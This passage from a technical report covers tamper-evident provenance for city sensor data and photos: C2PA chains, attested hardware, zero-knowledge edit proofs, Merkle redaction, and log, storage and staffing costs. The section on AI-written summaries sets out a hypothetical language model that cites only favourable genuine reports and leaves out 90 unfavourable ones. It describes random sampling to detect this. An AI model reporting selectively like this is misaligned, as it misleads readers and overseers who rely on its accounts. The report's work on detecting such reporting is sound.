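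The program validates the parent when it opens the photo and records the outcome. A reader who has only the cropped picture cannot fully repeat this check because, according to C2PA's security document, a viewer can validate only the last manifest's connection to the content. The reader therefore has to assume that each program accurately recorded what it received and did. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, call this assumption especially fragile for open-source and consumer software, which often has no safe place to keep a signing key.

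In a white paper, C2PA (2025) accepts that a picture's history may have gaps, but argues that people can still trust the picture because of who signed it last. This is reasonable for readers who trust the last signer, such as a newspaper, but it doesn't help readers who suspect that newspaper. The guidance also lets a publisher remove all capture and editing details in some cases and leave only its own publishing information, although it generally advises against replacing a history.

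Social media sites often strip manifests from pictures. The guidance suggests keeping a copy of each manifest in a repository, where people can find it using an invisible watermark in the picture or a visual fingerprint of it. In another example, someone takes an old video of civil unrest, replaces its manifest and presents it as recent. A news producer searches by fingerprint and finds the original manifest, which has an earlier timestamp. Fingerprints match only approximately, so a person still has to compare the two videos.

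### Processing in attested hardware

A device can also process data in a part of its hardware that the operating system cannot reach. *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012) proposed this for phones. The protected code checks the sensor's signature, shrinks or crops the photo, and passes it on with an attestation. Apple's servers develop signed pixels on a similar principle.

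This method can handle almost any calculation while keeping the originals private, but the reader has to trust the chip's maker and the protected code. The 2012 design guarantees nothing if an attacker compromises that code, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. The signature has to cover the sensor's settings as well as the reading, because some satellite-positioning receivers have a simulation mode that reports invented locations.

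An attestation would not have helped the residents' group much. The city's program, including its rule, would have run unmodified and produced a validly signed 20.0, so someone still has to read the program. The city could also choose which readings to give the program, unless the program requires a cosigned checkpoint and checks the numbering for gaps.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

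With a zero-knowledge proof, a newspaper can show that a published picture came from a signed original without revealing the original or asking readers to trust its editing software. Readers have the published picture *x*, a description of the edit *f* (such as the coordinates of a crop) and the camera's public key. The newspaper proves that it knows an original *w* and a signature *s* such that:

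- *f*(*w*) = *x*
- *s* is a valid signature on *w* under the camera's key

In VerITAS, the software turns the edit and the signature check into equations and encodes the numbers in them as polynomials. It commits to the polynomials, much as a hash commits to a file, and must then give their values at points it cannot choose. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is 100 million and there are about 2^256 possible points, a false polynomial has less than a one in 10^60 chance of passing one such test. Extra random values keep the answers from revealing the original.

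Proving that the newspaper hashed the original correctly takes the most computation. SHA-256 scrambles its input in many non-linear steps, each of which adds equations to the proof. Datta and colleagues have the camera use a different hash, whose outputs are weighted sums of the pixel values. Sums take little computation to prove, but a forger who could use numbers of any size could easily find another input with the same sums, so the proof must also show that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255.

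Greiner and colleagues kept this approach but changed the polynomials to save memory. They compared their system with three others by cropping away half of a picture on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory.

| System | Image size | Proving time | Peak memory | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS, fastest version | 33 megapixels | 6.7 minutes | 27.4 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
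| TilesProof-MT | 33 megapixels | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 297 seconds | 0.13 MB |
| VIMz | 33 megapixels | 112 minutes | 9.4 GB | 0.5 seconds | 0.01 MB |
| VerITAS, faster version | 4 megapixels, the most it could handle | 4.5 minutes | 27.4 GB | 19 seconds | 0.94 MB |

A newspaper makes a proof once, but every reader has to download and check it. HyperVerITAS's 363-megabyte proof is several times the size of the uncompressed photo, so VIMz would suit readers far better, even though its proof takes nearly two hours to make. Datta and colleagues handled a 30-megapixel image on a server with 131 gigabytes of memory. Their hash proof took 24 minutes to make and more than three minutes to verify. A second version took an hour to make but 0.22 seconds to verify.

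Progress has been fast. PhotoProof, a 2016 system, took 306 seconds to prove an edit to a 128-by-128-pixel picture, according to *ZK-IMG* (2022). HyperVerITAS handles about 2,000 times as many pixels in a third more time, though on newer hardware. Zhang, Zhou and Bünz (2026), in *Verifiable Compression of Images*, added JPEG compression, which earlier systems could not prove even though nearly every published photo goes through it. Their system takes 47 seconds for a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel picture, or two seconds if the camera makes a special commitment instead of an ordinary hash. Frolov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zk-Cinema*, extend such proofs to edited video.

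The software that makes and checks the proofs can still have flaws. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in VIMz that let people forge proofs for unauthorised images, and supplied a fix. VerITAS had a privacy flaw. When it converts a picture to greyscale, it gives readers each pixel's rounding remainder. On average, about 65,000 colours share a grey value, but only about 660 share both the grey value and the remainder. Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could use the remainders to reconstruct a close copy of the original, so their system hides the remainders.

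A bigger obstacle to adoption is that camera makers would have to add another hash, because C2PA recommends SHA-256, which the fast systems avoid. *Trust Nobody* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2025) presents a slower version that works with the signatures and hashes C2PA specifies. Succinct describes proofs for chains of edits as future work.

Even a perfect proof verifies only the listed edit. If a newspaper crops out the police officer a protester is shouting at, the proof will confirm that the photo is genuine and was only cropped, without revealing the part that would change a reader's mind. Someone both sides trust, such as a judge, may still need to see the original.

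| Method | Whom or what the reader has to trust, besides the original device | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| References to logged originals | The witnesses, and the archive that keeps the originals | Public data, such as air readings |
| Signed edit history | Every editing program and everyone who controls its key | Photos from a publisher the reader already trusts |
| Attested hardware | The chip's maker and whoever reviewed the program | Large calculations on private data |
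| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Private originals held by a publisher the reader distrusts |

### Withholding faces and locations

If the only edit is to leave something out, a Merkle tree links the edited picture to the original with almost no overhead. The camera divides the picture into tiles, hashes each tile with its own random value, builds a tree from the hashes and signs the root. To withhold a face, the newspaper replaces the tiles that show it with their hashes. The reader then recomputes the root, as with an inclusion proof, and compares it with the signed one.

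A picture of 6,632 by 4,976 pixels divides into 8,112 tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, counting the partial ones at the edges. If the newspaper hides a face that covers 30 tiles, it publishes at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, in their place. The reader can see which tiles the newspaper withheld, and if a court later orders the newspaper to reveal them, anyone can check them against the same root. The method also works for a form with a separate leaf for each field.

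The camera has to build the tree before it signs, because nobody can add one to an existing signature. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents a related signature that remains valid after a JPEG is cropped. But Datta and colleagues point out that blurring and resizing compute new pixel values, so leaving data out can't reproduce them. The camera can't sign the smaller version in advance, because the newspaper chooses the size later.

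A photo's metadata may need the same treatment. C2PA lets an editor remove an assertion, such as the location, and the *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* includes a field in the signed claim that lists what the editor removed. Readers then know that a location existed but learn nothing about it. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) replaces the location with a proof that it lies near a public reference point. A photographer could show that a picture was taken within five kilometres of the city hall without revealing the street. The proof takes seconds to make and milliseconds to check.

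### Summaries written by AI

A reader can check an average by recomputing it from the readings, but can't check an AI-written summary this way, because many different texts could summarise the same records and running the model again will often produce a different one. If the summary cites a logged record, an inclusion proof shows that the record exists and hasn't been changed since it was logged. The reader still has to open the record to check that the summary describes it correctly, and look at other records to see whether it is typical.

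Suppose the city asks a language model to summarise a year's 900 maintenance reports. The model writes that the network ran well and cites three reports, all genuine and accurately described. Someone who checks every citation will find nothing wrong, but won't see the 90 other reports that mention blocked inlets.

To test the selection, a reader needs the complete list of reports, which the log provides, and a random sample from it. As with an archive's spot checks, a small sample is enough: here, 50 reports would include at least one about blocked inlets more than 99% of the time. A public random value that appears after the summary should determine the sample, so that the city can't choose the reports or write the summary to fit them.

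The city can make this easier by logging the prompt, the model's version, every document the model received and, as with police drafts, the model's first output. C2PA manifests have a category for such inputs, but a manifest cannot show which documents shaped the text. Plain text files cannot contain a manifest, so it must be stored in a separate repository, and a paragraph copied into an e-mail will not include it.

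The city should also ask for claims that people can check, such as "90 of 900 reports mention a blocked inlet", rather than judgements such as "the network ran well". A reader can repeat the count from the log.

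## Estimating the cost at scale

Cryptography is one of the smallest costs of keeping a tamper-evident record. For the city's 1,000 air monitors, nearly all the money goes to paying people to visit monitors and investigate alarms. If the city also keeps video from 1,000 street cameras for several years, storage costs more than everything else.

### The log

The best public figures come from Certificate Transparency, whose logs are much busier than the city's would be. Aas put the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's old logs at close to seven figures. He named the relational database as the biggest contributor to the cost, with each six months of certificates taking up 7 to 10 terabytes. Letting people read whole logs required large database servers with fast disks and a lot of memory. Let's Encrypt also kept a second copy of the data in a cache.

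A static log, which publishes its tree as ordinary files, is far cheaper. Geomys runs one called Tuscolo for $10,000 a year, including hardware, rack space and bandwidth (Valsorda, *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*). In June 2026 it held about 337 gigabytes after compression. In April it needed only two processor cores and 300 megabytes of memory (Valsorda, 2026, *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats*). McPherrin warns that Let's Encrypt's static logs may cost more than Tuscolo, though still far less than its old ones.

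Merklemap disputes the size of the saving. At Amazon's database rate of $0.115 per gigabyte per month, storing 20 terabytes costs $27,600 a year. Merklemap thinks the whole database should cost at most $200,000 a year on Amazon, or under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. It argues that the rest of a seven-figure bill would have to be charges for outgoing data, which Aas never mentions. It also points out that Amazon's cloud business is a major sponsor of Let's Encrypt.

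The point about outgoing data is valid. According to Valsorda, operators of old-style logs reported sending 1 to 2 gigabits a second, or 3.9 to 7.9 petabytes a year, which would cost $197,000 to $394,000 at an assumed five cents a gigabyte. But Merklemap's storage figure is probably too low, because an operator has to keep several six-month databases online at once, with spare copies. Some of Let's Encrypt's old bill may therefore reflect Amazon's prices more than the log's design. The dispute hardly matters to the city, because storing its readings would cost only about $145 a year even at that database rate.

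Speed isn't a problem either. IPng Networks tested two static-log programs on an older Dell server. Sunlight accepted at least 4,400 entries a second. TesseraCT accepted 12,000 using the server's own disks, but only 800 with cloud-style storage and a separate database. For the library underneath TesseraCT, transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports more than 10,000 a second on local disks and 5,000 on Google's cloud. Real certificate logs receive roughly 300 a second, according to transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*. The city's 17 readings a second are less than half a percent of what Sunlight handled, and the city would need about 264,000 monitors to reach that rate.

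Hashing without signing is faster still. Yağız and colleagues built trees from more than 130,000 made-up sensor entries a second on a workstation, but their software took about 22 milliseconds to verify a single entry. At those speeds, rebuilding the tree for the city's whole year of 525.6 million readings would take a little over an hour, while checking the readings one by one would take 132 days. The university should therefore rebuild the tree and leave individual proofs to readers who need only a few entries.

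One server is enough for a log. Browsers require certificate logs to be available 99% of the time over three months, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime, and the city's monitors can store their readings until the log returns. Valsorda warns that ordinary backups don't help, because restoring one returns the log to an earlier state and loses entries its operator had already promised to keep. The city should spend the money on a second log instead.

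### Signatures, and how long to wait before signing

Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve method, produces 64-byte signatures. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the quantum-resistant ML-DSA, produces 2,420-byte signatures. If every reading is signed separately, a year of signatures takes up 33.6 gigabytes with Ed25519 and 1.27 terabytes with ML-DSA-44.

A monitor can reduce the overhead of signing every reading by collecting readings in a small Merkle tree and signing only the root. To check one reading from an hourly batch of 60, a reader needs the signature and at most six 32-byte hashes, or 192 bytes of hashes.

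| Each monitor signs | Signatures a year | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 | Longest time a reading waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading | 525.6 million | 33.6 GB | 1,272 GB | Under a second |
| Every 10 minutes | 52.6 million | 3.4 GB | 127 GB | 10 minutes |
| Every hour | 8.76 million | 0.56 GB | 21 GB | 1 hour |
| Every day | 365,000 | 0.02 GB | 0.9 GB | 1 day |

A reading has no protection until the monitor signs it. Suppose an intruder takes over the main board of monitor 417 at 12:55. With hourly signing, the intruder can rewrite the 55 readings since noon, and the monitor will sign the false values at 13:00. A power cut at 12:55 could also leave those readings unsigned. The monitor could send each reading to the log immediately, which would make later changes detectable, but without a signature nobody could show that the readings came from the monitor and not from someone at the city.

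The saving isn't worth this risk if storage is the only concern. At Amazon's standard rate of $0.023 per gigabyte per month, storing a year's worth of individual ML-DSA signatures costs $351 a year, compared with $6 for hourly signatures.

The city could also use both methods, signing each reading with Ed25519 and each hour's readings with ML-DSA. The signatures would take up about 55 gigabytes a year. Using both would help if the current doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves, such as the one Ed25519 uses, turn out to be justified. Someone who broke the Ed25519 key could forge a 12:31 reading, but the batch signed with ML-DSA at 13:00 would not include it.

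At the log, by contrast, batching entries for longer may not increase throughput. When IPng Networks tested Sunlight under a light load, with entries added every 0.2 seconds, 99% of submissions waited no more than about 0.21 seconds. Under a heavy load, throughput was about the same at intervals of 0.2 seconds and two seconds, and it rose to about 6,440 entries a second at 0.1 seconds.

On a blockchain, by contrast, shortening the wait between hashes is expensive. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated for their agent recorder, publishing one hash per 1,000 readings would cost the city about $1,200 a year and leave readings exposed for up to a minute. Publishing one hash per ten readings would reduce that to 0.6 seconds but cost about $121,000 a year.

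### Storing readings and video

At 200 bytes per signed reading, the city's air data come to 105 gigabytes a year. A thousand cameras recording at 5 megabits a second produce 19.7 petabytes a year, nearly 190,000 times as much. The table gives the cost of storing one copy of each year-long dataset for a year after it is complete.

| Service | Price per terabyte per month | Air readings | Video | Time to retrieve |
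|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 Standard | $21 to $23 | $29 | $4.97 million | Immediate |
| Backblaze B2 | $6.95 | $9 | $1.64 million | Immediate |
| Amazon Glacier Instant Retrieval | $4 | $5 | $946,000 | Immediate |
| Amazon Glacier Deep Archive | $0.99 | $1.25 | $234,000 | 12 to 48 hours |

The Deep Archive price comes from AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*, which also states that the write-once setting is available for archived files. Toor lists the volume discounts for S3 Standard. *AWS S3 Glacier Pricing in 2026* (Kanani, 2026) gives the Instant Retrieval rate, and *The Storage Squeeze* (Vervaet, 2026) gives Backblaze's rate, which rose in May.

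Reading archived video can cost more than storing it. Rojas (2026), in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month*, puts standard retrieval from Deep Archive at $0.02 per gigabyte, about the price of 20 months' storage. If the city checked every file from a year of video against its hash, retrieval alone would cost $394,000. Retrieving a random sample of 300 files, each containing an hour from one camera, would cost $13.50 for 675 gigabytes. The city therefore has to rely on spot checks, which will probably miss the loss of a single file.

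Moving video to another archive also costs money. Guillemet (2026), in *Cellar*, announces a price of €10 per terabyte for outgoing data at the French hosting company Clever Cloud. At that rate, sending out a year of the city's video once would cost €197,000.

This is a bad time for the city to buy its own disks. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that demand from AI data centres has doubled the price of hard disks. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* says that hard-disk supply is sold out through 2027 and implies a price of about $40 per terabyte. At that price, the disks for a year of video would cost about $800,000, or $160,000 a year if they lasted five years. Spare disks, servers, electricity and staff would be extra. Complete systems are also getting more expensive: *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By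 Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports increases of up to 40% on NetApp's hard-disk systems.

Prices may change again before a long retention period ends. Nobody can shorten that period in the strictest write-once mode, so locking one year of video for ten years would commit the city to about $2.3 million at today's archive price.

### Keeping less than everything

The simplest way to save money is to delete video after a fixed period. Keeping 30 days on Backblaze would cost $135,000 a year. Deep Archive charges for at least 180 days of storage, but keeping video there for the full 180 days would cost $115,000. The city could keep video six times as long for less money, if it can wait up to two days for a file and pay the retrieval fee.

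After deleting the video, the city can keep its hashes, which take up 17 gigabytes a year at one per camera-minute. A hash can be used to check a clip that a defendant obtained before the deletion, but not to recover one that nobody saved. The city should let people place a hold on video before it expires, although this helps only those who realize in time that they need it. Seema Misra's conviction stood for more than ten years, so under a 180-day limit the records would have been destroyed long before her appeal.

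Another option is to keep a sample permanently, such as one still picture per camera per minute. At an assumed 1 megabyte each, the pictures would take up 526 terabytes a year and cost about $6,200 a year to store in Deep Archive. They would often show whether a lorry was parked outside a building, but rarely who hit whom in a ten-second fight.

Keeping a random 1% of the hours costs only about $2,300. Such a sample can give a good estimate of how often something blocked the cameras, but it has a 1% chance of including the hour of a particular crime. As with the maintenance reports, a public random number drawn after the hashes are in the log should determine which hours to keep.

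None of this is necessary for the air readings, because storing even ten years of them in S3 Standard would cost $290 a year. The city only has to avoid storing each reading as a separate file in Deep Archive, which adds about 40 kilobytes of indexing data to every file. The added data would turn 105 gigabytes of readings into more than 21 terabytes.

### Devices

Signing adds little to the price of a professional camera. Since 2 December 2026, individual photographers have been able to buy Sony's signing licence for $24.99 a year, according to Stout in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. They need a compatible camera, which generally costs about $2,000 or more. Sharing verification reports also requires credits. A free plan includes one credit a month, and the most expensive plan includes 100 a month for $19.99. A photographer on that plan pays about $265 a year, including the licence.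 If the maker of the city's street cameras charged the same licence fee, 1,000 licences would cost about $25,000 a year.

Prices for sealed safeguards cameras are harder to find. Stotles' *Framework supply contract regarding the supply of NGSS equipment, software and service* records a €4 million contract between Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority, and the supplier Dr Neumann Elektronik. NGSS is the family of sealed cameras that the IAEA also uses. The sum covers equipment, software and service, so it does not show the price of one camera.

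For a small sensor, a secure element costs roughly a dollar in bulk, and perhaps $10 once the manufacturer has fitted it and loaded its certificate. A signature might take 0.1 seconds at 15 milliamps and 3.3 volts, which is about 5 millijoules. Signing 1,440 readings a day uses about 7 joules. The fan and laser in an air monitor might use 35,000 joules a day, so signing makes no practical difference to the power it needs.

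The energy used by signing matters more in a battery-powered sensor without a fan. Signing once a minute for a year would use about 8% of the energy in two lithium AA cells, and transmitting the signatures could use much more. LoRaWAN, a low-power radio network common in such sensors, limits a message to 51 bytes at its slowest European setting. An Ed25519 signature takes two of these messages and an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 48. ML-DSA may be practical for these devices only if they sign hourly or even daily.

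### People

Staff costs depend mostly on how many alarms the city investigates and how often somebody visits the monitors. The figures here are based on an assumed staff cost of $60 an hour, including overheads, and a full-time year of 1,700 hours.

If each of the 24 false alarms a day in the earlier example takes 15 minutes to check, the desk work takes 2,190 hours a year and costs about $131,000. If one alarm in 20 also leads to a three-hour site visit, the visits add $79,000 a year. Loosening the test to halve the number of alarms would save $105,000 a year, but the test would then miss more small manipulations.

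Two routine inspections of each monitor a year, at an hour and a half each including travel, would cost $180,000. Four a year would cost another $180,000 and shorten the longest possible gap between an inspection that finds a monitor intact and the discovery of a break-in from six months to three.

Nuclear inspectors spend far more time per visit. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023 on more than 3,000 verifications, or nearly five days each. They did so even though the agency had cameras and seals and could already monitor 137 facilities remotely a few years earlier, according to a flyer from an American Nuclear Society meeting.

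Running a log takes less work. Valsorda thinks one person working office hours can probably keep a certificate log within the browsers' availability limit. The budget allows one full-time post, split between the city and the university, to run the city's logs and read their entries, and a quarter of a post to issue and revoke keys and renew timestamps before the old methods fail. It doesn't cover an emergency such as the failure of P-256, when replacing the signing board in every monitor might cost $50,000 for parts and $90,000 for labour.

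### The city's budget

Staff account for about 95% of the cost of the air network. If every task took half as long as assumed, staff would still account for more than 90%. Storing the video costs more than the air network's entire staff bill once the city holds a little over two years of footage, even with only one copy in the cheapest archive.

| Annual cost | From published prices | Estimated | Basis |
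|---|---|---|---|
| Two static logs | $20,000 | | Twice Tuscolo's cost, although the city's logs would be much less busy |
| Three copies of a year's readings, signatures and tree hashes | $120 | | 143 GB per copy in S3 Standard |
| Signing chips | | $2,000 | $10 each, lasting five years |
| Witnesses and timestamps | | $2,600 | Seven servers at $20 a month, and hourly timestamps at 10 cents |
| Desk work on false alarms | | $131,400 | 24 a day, 15 minutes each |
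| Site visits after alarms | | $78,800 | 438 visits of three hours |
| Routine inspections | | $180,000 | 2,000 visits of an hour and a half |
| Operating and monitoring the logs | | $102,000 | One full-time post |
| Key management | | $25,500 | A quarter of a post |
| Total for the air network | $20,120 | $522,300 | |
| Extra for 180 days of video | $115,000 | | One copy in Deep Archive, without retrieval |
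| Or, for each full year of video the city holds | $234,000 | | One copy in Deep Archive, without retrieval |
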